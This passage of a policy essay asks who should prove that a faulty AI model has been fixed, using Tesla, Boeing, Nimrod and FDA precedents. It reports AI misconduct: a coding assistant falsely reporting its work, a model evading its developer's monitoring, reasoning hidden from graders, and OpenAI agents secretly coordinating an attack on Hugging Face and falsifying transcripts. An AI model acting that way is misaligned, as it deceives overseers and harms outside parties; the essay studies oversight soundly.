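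In May 2024, the agency asked Tesla for large amounts of information about how it had developed the update. Fortune (2024) reports that the questions focused on how Tesla had used human behaviour to test whether the recall was effective. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. More than two years after the request, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion.

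Those questions came five months after the recall. Tesla chose and installed the remedy, and the regulator then had to work out whether it was adequate while people kept using Autopilot. If Tesla had been required to keep Autopilot off until it proved the remedy adequate, the camera test alone might have kept it off. It's unclear whether that would have saved lives, because it would have prevented crashes caused by inattentive drivers who trusted Autopilot too much but might have caused others if Autopilot sometimes brakes when a driver wouldn't.

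### Weak and strong precaution

Supporters of the precautionary principle offer it as a general answer to cases like this, but they don't all mean the same thing by the principle. The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't require any particular measure or mention the burden of proof.

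The Wingspread Statement is the best-known strong version of the precautionary principle. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote it in 1998, after a meeting at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. It applies to any activity that "raises threats of harm", serious or not, and calls for precautions even when nobody has fully established cause and effect. It also explicitly places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent rather than the public, which makes it close to the opposite of permissionless innovation. However, it doesn't set a standard of proof.

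The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the most influential objection to the precautionary principle, notably in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He considers the weak version sensible but rather obvious. He objects to the strong version because it gives no guidance at all, not because it is too cautious. Keeping a new drug off the market avoids its side effects but leaves some patients untreated. Banning a pesticide protects wildlife but may let malaria spread. Since restrictions threaten harm too, a principle that forbids whatever threatens harm forbids the product, the restriction and every compromise between them. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, they tend to fear new risks more than familiar ones and to feel losses more keenly than missed benefits. The Fifth Circuit made a similar point about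 one particular restriction in its remarks about brakes.

The philosopher Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that Sunstein has left out part of the principle. Steel says anyone who applies it must specify how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what precaution to take. The precaution must then pass a test of consistency, which it fails if the same version of the principle, with the same thresholds, also forbids it. Suppose the threshold is "a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe". Unchecked climate change meets it, but a gradually rising carbon tax doesn't, so the principle recommends the tax without also forbidding it. If several precautions pass, Steel's test of efficiency favours the one with the fewest harmful side effects.

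This answers the objection that precaution forbids everything. It doesn't settle who sets the thresholds, and a clever advocate could look for ones that forbid only what they already disliked. Steel's requirement that both sides face the same thresholds makes this harder, though I would not say impossible.

Noah Sachs, a law professor, defends the strong version differently in "Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics" (2011). He treats it as a default rule that a company whose activity poses a serious threat must show that the risk is acceptable before going ahead. Because the rule applies to companies and not to everything the regulator does, it doesn't forbid its own enforcement. That solves the logical problem, but Sunstein could still object that a clear rule may do more harm than good.

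Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, would use precaution more sparingly. In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), he recommends avoiding the worst realistic outcome only when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, some options could have unacceptable outcomes, and people care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. Although Sunstein criticizes the precautionary principle, his view of catastrophic risks is fairly close to its defenders'. He accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people consider what the precautions cost.

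### Precaution and a repaired AI model

The weak version hardly applies to the coding assistant, whose false reports seldom cause serious or irreversible harm, so the official would have to rely on ordinary consumer protection. It does apply to a powerful model that has evaded its developer's monitoring. The developer couldn't argue that the official should do nothing until somebody proved that the evasion had survived the repair. The official could impose cost-effective measures such as outside monitoring, restricted access, or a permission that expires after three months. But the weak version doesn't determine who loses if the evidence about the repair is evenly balanced, so it is compatible with either burden of proof.

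Taken literally, the strong version covers both models. The coding assistant would stay off sale until its maker showed that the retraining worked, which seems heavy-handed for a fault that customers can tolerate occasionally. The model that evades monitoring would stay out of use, perhaps indefinitely, unless the regulator accepted good safeguards in place of a proven repair.

Sunstein's objection becomes serious if people depend on the model. Suppose that hospitals use it to detect attacks on their computer networks, so that withdrawing it could also endanger patients. If a plausible story about serious harm is enough to trigger the principle, the principle forbids both keeping and withdrawing the model, and this version fails Steel's test of consistency. The official could instead require documented evidence of the danger. The model's evasion has already happened and been documented. The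 danger of withdrawal depends largely on what the hospitals could use instead. If the developer's previous model detects attacks nearly as well and doesn't evade monitoring, withdrawal passes the test. If nothing else works, the official would need a narrower precaution, such as letting only the hospitals keep the model, under outside supervision.

AI models may lack a substitute less often than asbestos brakes did, because developers usually still have the previous version. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, so customers mainly lost an improvement. But an older version may share the fault or have worse ones. A regulator should compare the two versions before forcing everyone back to the older one, just as the EPA should have compared asbestos brakes with their substitutes.

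Steel's preference for the precaution with the fewest harmful side effects sounds much like TSCA's requirement to choose the "least burdensome" one. The difference is who has to prove whether a milder measure is enough. The EPA had to rule out every milder measure before it could ban asbestos. If the developer bore that burden, the maker of the coding assistant could propose its log-checking program as an alternative to withdrawal and show how many false reports the program catches. The official would then have one proposal to examine instead of many, but would have to examine it, and ECHA never examined most of the dossiers it received.

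## Does the developer's better knowledge settle who should bear the burden?

The company that retrained the coding assistant knows far more about the repair than the official, who has only the announcement and the results of 1,000 clean tasks. The company has the retraining examples, the version from before the retraining, and logs of what the assistant did on real jobs. It also knows which answers the training rewarded. If it tried four other repairs first, it knows how they failed, and if it ran six sets of tests and announced one, it has the results of the other five.

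Most of the information the official lacks affects how strong those clean tasks are as evidence. For instance, the official can only guess how often this kind of retraining works, and the company's failed attempts are probably the best evidence anyone has. This gap in knowledge is one argument for placing the burden of proof on the company. Asma Shora, a visiting fellow at Cambridge, argues in the Hindustan Times that the onus lies on AI companies because only they have the models and the records needed to understand them.

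The company's better knowledge is a good reason to make it hand over its records, but a weaker reason to make it lose if the records don't settle the matter.

### Facts that only one side knows

Courts sometimes make a party prove a fact because that party has "peculiar knowledge" of it. In 1816 an English court heard the case of a man who possessed pheasants and hares. Only people with certain qualifications, such as owning enough land, could then lawfully keep game. The court held that the man had to prove he had one of the qualifications, rather than requiring the prosecutor to prove he had none of about ten. Later courts applied the same reasoning to driving licences.

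The rule works well for a licence because the driver knows whether he has one and can show it in a few seconds. A developer has better access to the evidence than others do, but it doesn't know whether the misreporting is gone either.

The parents in *Schaffer* relied on the peculiar-knowledge rule to argue that the school district should bear the burden of persuasion. Justice O'Connor, writing for the Court, accepted that school districts have a "natural advantage" in information, but said Congress had addressed this by letting parents inspect the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation of their child. The Court therefore left the burden of persuasion on the parents. Justice Ginsburg dissented, partly because she thought the district was still much better placed to show that its plan was adequate.

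Either approach could work for AI. Under O'Connor's approach, a law would give the official the old version of the assistant, the logs and the records of the failed repairs, and the official would have to prove that the fault remained. Under Ginsburg's, the company would have to prove that it had fixed the fault, because people who have worked on a model for a year will understand its records better than an official who received them last week.

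### What a developer's silence implies

The official may not need to force the company to disclose anything. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that sellers who can prove how good their product is will often do so voluntarily, because buyers otherwise assume the worst.

Suppose three developers have each retrained a model, and each knows from its own tests how likely its fix is to work. The first developer's fix has a 90% chance, the second's 60% and the third's 20%. Each can prove its figure by publishing its tests, but until then the official can't tell the developers apart. If all three stay silent, the official assumes the average, which is about 57%. The first developer can do much better than that, so it publishes. A silent developer must now be one of the other two, whose average is 40%. The second developer had little to gain from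 publishing when the official assumed 57%, but it would now gain 20 points, so it publishes too. Only the third developer is still silent, and the official can infer that its fix probably failed.

An English judge used similar reasoning in 1722. A chimney sweep's boy had found a jewel and taken it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and wouldn't give them back. Nobody could tell the court what the stones were worth, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them and showed otherwise. Similarly, if the maker of the coding assistant refused to hand over the version from before the retraining, an official could assume that the old version would also have passed the 1,000 tasks. The clean result would then be no evidence that the retraining worked.

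However, this only works under certain conditions. The table shows how the same three developers would behave if one of those conditions failed.

| Situation | Who publishes | Official's estimate for a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing is free, and the official can check the figures | The first and second | 20% |
| Publishing costs a developer as much as losing 25 points of the official's confidence | Only the first | 40% |
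| Each developer has a 50% chance of having no test results | The first and second, if they have results | About 48% |
| The official can't check the figures | Anyone can claim 90%, so the claims mean nothing | 57%, as for everyone |

In the second row, disclosing the test results might reveal a trade secret. The second developer then has a legitimate reason to keep quiet, and the third can keep quiet too and appear to have the same reason. In the third row, a silent developer may not have run the tests, so the official can't conclude much from its silence.

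Developers who are excused for faults they didn't know about have a reason not to look for them. The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a law requiring sellers to disclose test results can make this worse. Under such a law, buyers presume that a seller who discloses nothing has run no tests, so they stop treating silence as a bad sign. A duty to disclose results therefore needs to come with a duty to test.

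A developer can also mislead the official with genuine results by choosing which ones to publish. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the antidepressant trials published in medical journals with those that drug companies had registered with the FDA. About 94% of the published trials appeared to show that the drugs worked, but the FDA judged only 51% of the registered trials positive. Doctors who read the journals couldn't treat the missing trials as bad news because they didn't know those trials existed. An official could avoid this problem by making the developer register each test of a repair before running it.

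### An all-clear from OpenAI

OpenAI discovered that, while training some of its models, it had mistakenly let the AI graders that scored the models' work see their written reasoning. Overseers rely on that reasoning to spot misalignment, and a model that loses points for what it writes there may learn to leave things out. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had much effect.

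OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI and estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the mistake should cause. But OpenAI's tests could have missed a small effect. For example, a model might have learned not to mention a rare but alarming goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. How likely this was depended on the amount of training involved, which OpenAI didn't publish because the figure was commercially sensitive.

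The reviewer considered three ways of treating what OpenAI had left out. A reader could assume that it would support OpenAI's conclusion, disregard OpenAI's unsupported claims, or assume that OpenAI had selected its evidence to persuade. The findings looked very reasonable under the first assumption but "absolutely not convincing" under the last. Grossman and Milgrom's official would make the last assumption, which seems harsh when a company has an honest commercial reason for keeping a figure secret.

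Asking OpenAI for information worked better than drawing conclusions from what it left out. After the reviewer complained that crucial information was missing, OpenAI added answers to all the most important questions. This depended on the reviewer knowing what to ask and OpenAI being willing to answer.

### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 without knowing enough to ask the right questions about its flight-control software, MCAS. MCAS could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

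*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, a result he found "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.

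Boeing also misled the FAA more directly. According to a Justice Department agreement with the company, two of its technical pilots deceived the FAA group that decided how much extra training airline pilots would need for the MAX. As a result, the group based its decision on incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS.

The FAA relied partly on Boeing employees it had authorised to check designs on its behalf. One of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA. The committee's staff found that some of these concerns, including what MCAS would do if a sensor failed, later proved central to both crashes.

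In Grossman and Milgrom's theory, an official would have treated Boeing's silence about pilots' reaction times as a bad sign. The FAA couldn't, because it didn't know Boeing had measured them.

But a lack of information doesn't fully explain what the FAA did between the crashes. After the Lion Air crash, it knew that a bad sensor could make MCAS dangerous. In December 2018 its own analysis suggested that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it wasn't repaired. The FAA warned pilots and let airlines keep flying the MAX while Boeing worked on new software.

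On 12 March 2019, two days after the second MAX crash, the FAA announced that its review of the data "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the plane the next day (FAA, 2021), after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. The FAA did have new evidence from the crash site and from satellites, but it had also lowered its standard, and now treated uncertainty about the cause as a reason to ground the plane rather than to let it fly. Its grounding order cited only similarities between the crashes that warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause" (FAA, 2019).

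Getting the plane flying again took 20 months, partly because the review uncovered other problems. Many people had expected a simple software update to do it quickly. Boeing made MCAS less powerful and had it use two sensors, according to PBS's *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*. The FAA's own pilots and engineers tested the changes in flight. According to an FAA letter, the agency also asked a panel of experts from NASA, the US Air Force and elsewhere, none of whom had worked on the original certification, to review the new software.

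When the FAA lifted the grounding order in November 2020, it required specific design changes, maintenance on parked planes, and its own approval of each American airline's revised pilot training before the planes could return to service. It also kept for itself the job of inspecting every MAX that Boeing had built during the grounding.

Boeing needed to convince the FAA throughout those 20 months, but it still wasn't entirely forthcoming. In October 2019 it handed over messages it had found some months earlier, in which two employees had discussed their dealings with the FAA during the original certification. The burden of persuasion gives a company a reason to produce evidence in its favour, but the company may still withhold unfavourable evidence.

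The official reviewing the coding assistant would have a harder job than the FAA in one respect, because nobody can inspect a retrained model for the equivalent of a second sensor.

### A safety case that missed the danger

A duty to submit a safety case might not have helped the FAA much. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that had existed for decades. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod only a few years earlier, and it should have identified the danger.

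Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave the Ministry of Defence the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ, which the ministry was paying for independent advice, approved the safety case without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that people assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Preparing the safety case had become a matter of paperwork, and the result was what safety engineers call "paper safety". The maker of the coding assistant could easily end up with the same result.

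Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* raises the similar concern that AI researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will look less hard for evidence that it isn't, especially if their employer would release the model whatever they found. It recommends that companies instead publish risk reports, which collect the significant evidence on both sides. Outside experts would review each report and comment publicly on whether the company had removed anything important.

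The essay also considers the objection that when evidence is scarce and companies can hide it or avoid looking for it, a developer required to make a safety case would have to conclude that it can't show its model is safe. A risk report might instead conclude that there is no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to proceed. The author agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects that emphasizing safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and doubts that a bad one would alarm anyone enough to stop a release. That seems right when nobody has the power to stop it. The objection is much stronger if the official can keep the assistant off sale until the company makes an adequate case, because a bad safety case would then block the sale.

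### Six days at OpenAI

A developer can have every record of its models' actions and still not know what they are doing. In the summer of 2026, outsiders got an unusually close look at OpenAI's records of one such case. OpenAI had been testing how well its AI agents could exploit security flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been looking for clues about how OpenAI's software would score them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening.

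OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators found over six days at OpenAI's offices. They read or analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

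They also found a good way to check for missing evidence. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a broader search. They then took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. This showed that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages, although many transcripts had small gaps. An official could do something similar by picking random customer jobs and asking the company for the matching logs.

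Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and that the agreed scope was seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how OpenAI could correct it, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. The investigators therefore couldn't say whether any repair would work.

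They also couldn't run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it. This was probably a sensible precaution, but if OpenAI later claimed that a successor no longer behaved this way, nobody outside the company could compare the two unless OpenAI restored access.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators left much of the analysis to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. About 5% of the attacking agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They also found that agents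 had falsified parts of their own transcripts in about 7% of cases, always on a small scale.

Critics objected to the word "independent" in the investigation's title. OpenAI chose the investigators, could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of their work, and can decline to invite them next time. Shora argues that even an independent auditor sees only what the company allows. The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

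The critics have a point, but the investigators were open about all this, which is a reason to trust what they did report. They also state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. And OpenAI gave them more data when they asked, though it could have refused.

The outside investigators' work isn't confirmation of OpenAI's account, though. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says their assessment informed the company's own analysis, but the investigators didn't see the report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope.

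### Evidence before verification

A month later, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, made a broader argument in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She thinks it is premature to have outside evaluators verify AI companies' promises and safety cases, as some have proposed, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. For instance, companies report how their models score on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra would rather have companies and outside investigators first produce much more concrete evidence, and publish as much of it as possible.

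She expects publication to help companies learn from one another's methods, which they now do mainly by reading public documents. It would also let scientists outside the industry join the discussion, and they have less to gain than companies do from moving fast. Outsiders could judge the evaluators too, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Publication also partly answers the criticism of her own investigation, since readers can examine much of the evidence themselves. She admits that the published version leaves out the code she and her colleagues used and the instructions they gave to the AI models that helped them.

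Cotra's case for gathering evidence first is much stronger for a powerful model that evades its developer's monitoring than for the coding assistant. The assistant's maker could already make a claim precise enough for an official to check against the logs, such as that it makes at most 1 false report in 1,000 jobs. Nobody can yet make such a checkable claim about the powerful model.

Publication has drawbacks. If a company published its test questions, they might end up in its own training data, and its next model could pass because it had seen the answers. Some results would reveal trade secrets. A company that expected to publish embarrassing results might stop looking for them. The official could reduce the first two problems by seeing everything in confidence and publishing an edited version, but only requiring companies to test would address the third.

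Gathering evidence first also doesn't settle what should happen by default. Cotra wants companies to keep slowing down voluntarily when safety requires it, and eventually to face enforced common standards. Until those standards exist, a company could publish strong evidence that its retraining had failed and still put the assistant back on sale.

### Producing evidence and judging it

The developer's better knowledge justifies a heavy burden of production. Before the coding assistant returns to sale, its maker should hand over the old version, the relevant logs, the failed repairs and the results of every test it ran. It should also have to run any tests the official reasonably asks for. If it withholds evidence without a good reason, the official should be able to assume the evidence was unfavourable, as the jury did with the goldsmith's stones.

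The developer understands the model best, which is some reason to let it judge the evidence as well. An outside judge will misunderstand things, and Wijk and colleagues needed three visits to establish what they were looking at. But Boeing and BAE understood their aircraft better than anyone, and each had a commercial interest in a particular answer. The panel that reviewed the new MCAS software is a better example to follow, because its members had the expertise to understand Boeing's evidence and had no earlier decision of their own to defend.

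Whether the developer should also bear the burden of persuasion depends partly on how well it has met the burden of production. If the official had all the developer's evidence and could understand it, knowledge would no longer be a reason to put the burden on either side, and the decision would have to rest on other arguments, such as who created the risk. In practice the official will usually know less, often because the developer has withheld information. The more the developer withholds, the stronger the case for making it bear the burden of persuasion.

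## How does the cost of delay compare with the cost of declaring a fix too early?

An official who has all the company's evidence will usually still have some doubt. Suppose the official thinks there is a 2% chance that the fault survived the retraining. Whether that is low enough to declare the fault fixed depends on how much harm it would do and how much would be lost by waiting longer.

Let q be the probability that the fault remains, H the harm if the model returns to service with the fault, and D the loss from waiting. The model should return only if q × H is less than D.

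Suppose that keeping a model out of use for a month costs $1 million, and that returning it to use with the fault would do $200 million of harm. If there is a 2% chance that the fault remains, the expected harm is $4 million, so it is better to wait. The developer then runs a further test that a faulty model would pass only 10% of the time, and the model passes. That lowers the chance that the fault remains to about 0.2% and the expected harm to about $0.4 million. Another month of waiting would still cost $1 million, so the developer should return the model to use.

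This rule sets the standard of proof. The model can return once q is below D/H, which is 0.5% in the example, so the official must be more than 99.5% sure that the fault is gone.

| Harm from returning a faulty model, compared with the cost of waiting | How sure the official must be that the fault is gone |
|---|---|
| Twice as large | 50% |
| 10 times as large | 90% |
| 200 times as large | 99.5% |
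| 100,000 times as large | 99.999% |

The maker of the coding assistant could show only an 83% chance that its fix had worked. If the false reports would harm customers three times as much as a month without the assistant, 83% is high enough, because the 17% chance of failure makes the expected harm about half that of waiting. If they would do ten times as much harm, 83% is too low, because the expected harm is 1.7 times that of waiting.

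The burden of proof matters when nobody can estimate q well enough to apply the rule. Suppose one expert puts q at 0.1% and another at 5%, and the official has no good reason to prefer either. The expected harm is then $0.2 million or $10 million, so the rule would return the model to use under the first estimate and keep it out of use under the second. Neither the developer nor the regulator can show whether q is below 0.5%, so the model stays out of use if the developer bears the burden and returns if the regulator does.

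A developer's record of earlier repairs, including failed ones, would give the experts a common starting point. Drug companies can use earlier evidence in a similar way. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance describes such a starting estimate as information from before the study rather than a subjective belief.

The rule also assumes that waiting removes the risk, which is true only if someone learns something in the meantime. The test in the example would catch nine in ten faulty models, so it would avoid $3.6 million of expected harm and is well worth a month's delay. A test that caught only one in ten would avoid $0.4 million. If no better test exists, the official has to decide whether to keep the model out of use until someone invents one, and D is then the cost of that much longer wait.

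A developer could apply the rule honestly and still reach a different answer from the official. If it expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, its own expected loss is $0.4 million, and a month without sales may cost it more than that. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes a similar problem with very advanced AI, where selfish actors should be willing to take bigger gambles than is rational for humanity.

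### What economists learned from drugs

Economists have argued about these two costs for drugs for half a century. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, studied the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs work. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted an equation to the earlier years that predicted the number of new drugs mainly from the size of the drug market. It predicted about 41 a year for the later period too, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

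He estimated that patients were losing $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and about $50 million more from weaker price competition. They saved far less by not buying useless drugs, because these seemed about as common among new drugs as before the law. The law had reduced the supply of good and bad drugs alike. Overall, it cost patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on drugs.

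Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, describes the hostile reception. The FDA told a Senate hearing in 1973 that the number of important new drugs hadn't fallen, and that nobody could put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman wasn't a pharmacologist and wouldn't vouch for any, though he mentioned two heart drugs sold in Britain, practolol and oxprenolol. The pharmacologist William Wardell then compared the US with Britain in detail and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from the FDA's caution. An FDA official later retracted the agency's statements on the subject. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

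Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas raised a more technical objection in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, which was that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his equation couldn't explain. Chemists might have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more careful even without a change in the law. Britain didn't tighten its own rules much until 1971, so they used it for comparison. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. They concluded that the law had roughly doubled the cost of a new drug (their main estimate was a factor of 2.3), so Peltzman had probably exaggerated a real effect.

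Most of that effect came from requiring proof for every new drug, which discouraged companies from developing some of them. A rule about known faults would apply only to products that had already gone wrong, so it should do much less harm.

Seidman also explains why officials might wait too long. Patients injured by a drug are easy to identify, whereas patients who would have benefited from an unavailable drug usually don't know it. One FDA commissioner said he couldn't find any congressional hearing about the agency's failure to approve a drug. This bias should be weaker for an AI model that people were already using, because they know what they have lost and will complain.

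In 1992 Congress gave the FDA deadlines for reviewing drugs, and the agency began to approve a disproportionate number in the two months before a deadline. Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, found that these drugs were two to three times more likely to be withdrawn over safety than drugs approved in the months after the deadline, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008). *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) makes a broader comparison and reports a smaller difference: 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the 1992 law later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market, against 21.2 before it. Better monitoring might explain some of that increase, and neither comparison counts the patients who benefited from getting a good drug sooner. But Carpenter's result is a reason not to let a developer announce the date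 of a model's return before seeing the test results.

### How the best standard varies

Drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that doesn't work. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) calculates what this chance should be for 25 leading causes of death. It weighs the harm from a useless drug's side effects against the harm from rejecting a good drug, which it bases on how much death and disability each disease causes. It also counts the harm from delay, because every extra patient in a trial makes everybody else wait longer.

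| Disease | Severity, from 0 to 1 | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

A later version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives similar ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer, so the usual 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

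These percentages correspond to how often a faulty model passes its test, not to q. If half of the drugs entering trials work, as Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed, about 22% of the approved drugs for pancreatic cancer would be useless, compared with about 1% for prostate cancer.

They also assumed that every drug's side effects do the same amount of harm, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The reasoning applies only partly to AI, because a dying patient who tries a doubtful drug takes the risk personally, while a faulty model can hurt people who get nothing from it. But as with drugs, the best standard for a repair should depend on what users would do without the model. A hospital with no other way to detect attacks on its network could reasonably accept a retrained model that a restaurant should refuse.

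### What waiting costs

The most obvious downside of keeping a repaired model out of use is that customers lose its benefits. For the coding assistant, this mostly means that customers do some work later or by hand, and they recover most of the benefit when the assistant returns.

Even with a long delay, customers may lose less than it seems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab that devotes all its computing power to safety research for a time and then resumes development. In one version, customers got nothing for the first two years but lost only 13% of the total value over five, because the lab's computing power keeps growing and most of the value comes late. That figure comes from a scenario, not a measurement, and applies to a whole lab. Customers would lose far less if one model were withheld for a month, especially if its predecessor were still available,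 though a hospital couldn't undo an attack that succeeded during that month.

The race argument is that a less careful rival will gain ground while a careful developer waits. Gan takes his figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. The group thinks the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped improving its models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models negotiated pauses, also finds that a leader could pause alone for about 12 months before a follower overtook it. This doesn't independently confirm the group's estimate, because the paper calibrates its model to a 12-month catch-up time.

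If a developer withholds one faulty model, its researchers can keep working with its other models, so a month's wait should shorten its lead by less than a month. Several long waits could erase the lead, which would be hard to recover if better models speed up research on the next ones. But every developer can argue that waiting would help its rivals, and if regulators always accept that argument, no developer will ever wait. The argument is also weakest for the worst faults, because a developer doesn't gain much by being first with a model that evades its monitoring.

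Waiting could also slow down safety research, since nobody can study a fault without the model that has it. The slowdown is close to zero if researchers keep their access, even if the public doesn't have the model. But they may lose evidence from ordinary use, such as the calculator hacking that OpenAI's tests underestimated.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents this as a choice between learning by doing, which is risky if the technology turns out to be irreversible, and learning by waiting, which delays benefits people want now. The paper noted in June 2026 that more powerful AI systems hadn't caused significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following month.

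### What an early return costs

The harm from returning a faulty model to service grows with the number of people who use it. Most of the harm from the coding assistant is reversible, since the company can withdraw the model again and customers can rerun their tests, but some customers will already have released broken software. The harm from the model that evades monitoring may be impossible to reverse.

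A hidden fault can also spread to later models if the developer uses the faulty model to write their training examples or grade their answers. In the 2025 paper "Subliminal Learning", Cloud and colleagues had a model with harmful tendencies write lists of numbers, filtered out the numbers with bad associations, and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. The copy picked up the harmful tendencies. This didn't happen when the two models had different starting points, so a fault probably wouldn't spread this way to every successor. Nobody knows how often it happens in commercial development. The spread becomes harder to reverse with each new model, because the developer may have to discard everything built with the faulty one.

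Announcing that the problem is fixed also makes people less watchful. The engineers move to other work, and customers stop checking reports against the logs. A fault that they would have noticed in a week might then last for months, so the announcement increases H. The developer can easily reverse or avoid this by keeping the monitoring it introduced when it found the problem.

A failed fix also reduces trust in the company. An official who wrongly accepted its last announcement will reasonably start with a higher q next time. Trust in other developers may fall too, because outsiders can't easily tell a careful repair from a careless one. Trust tends to return slowly, but it does return, so the loss of trust alone would rarely justify a long wait.

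### A partial return

Some of these costs are smaller if only a few customers get the model back. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommends combining a tax on risky research with a hard limit on the amount of experimentation, similar to the "sandboxes" in which regulators let companies try new products on a small scale.

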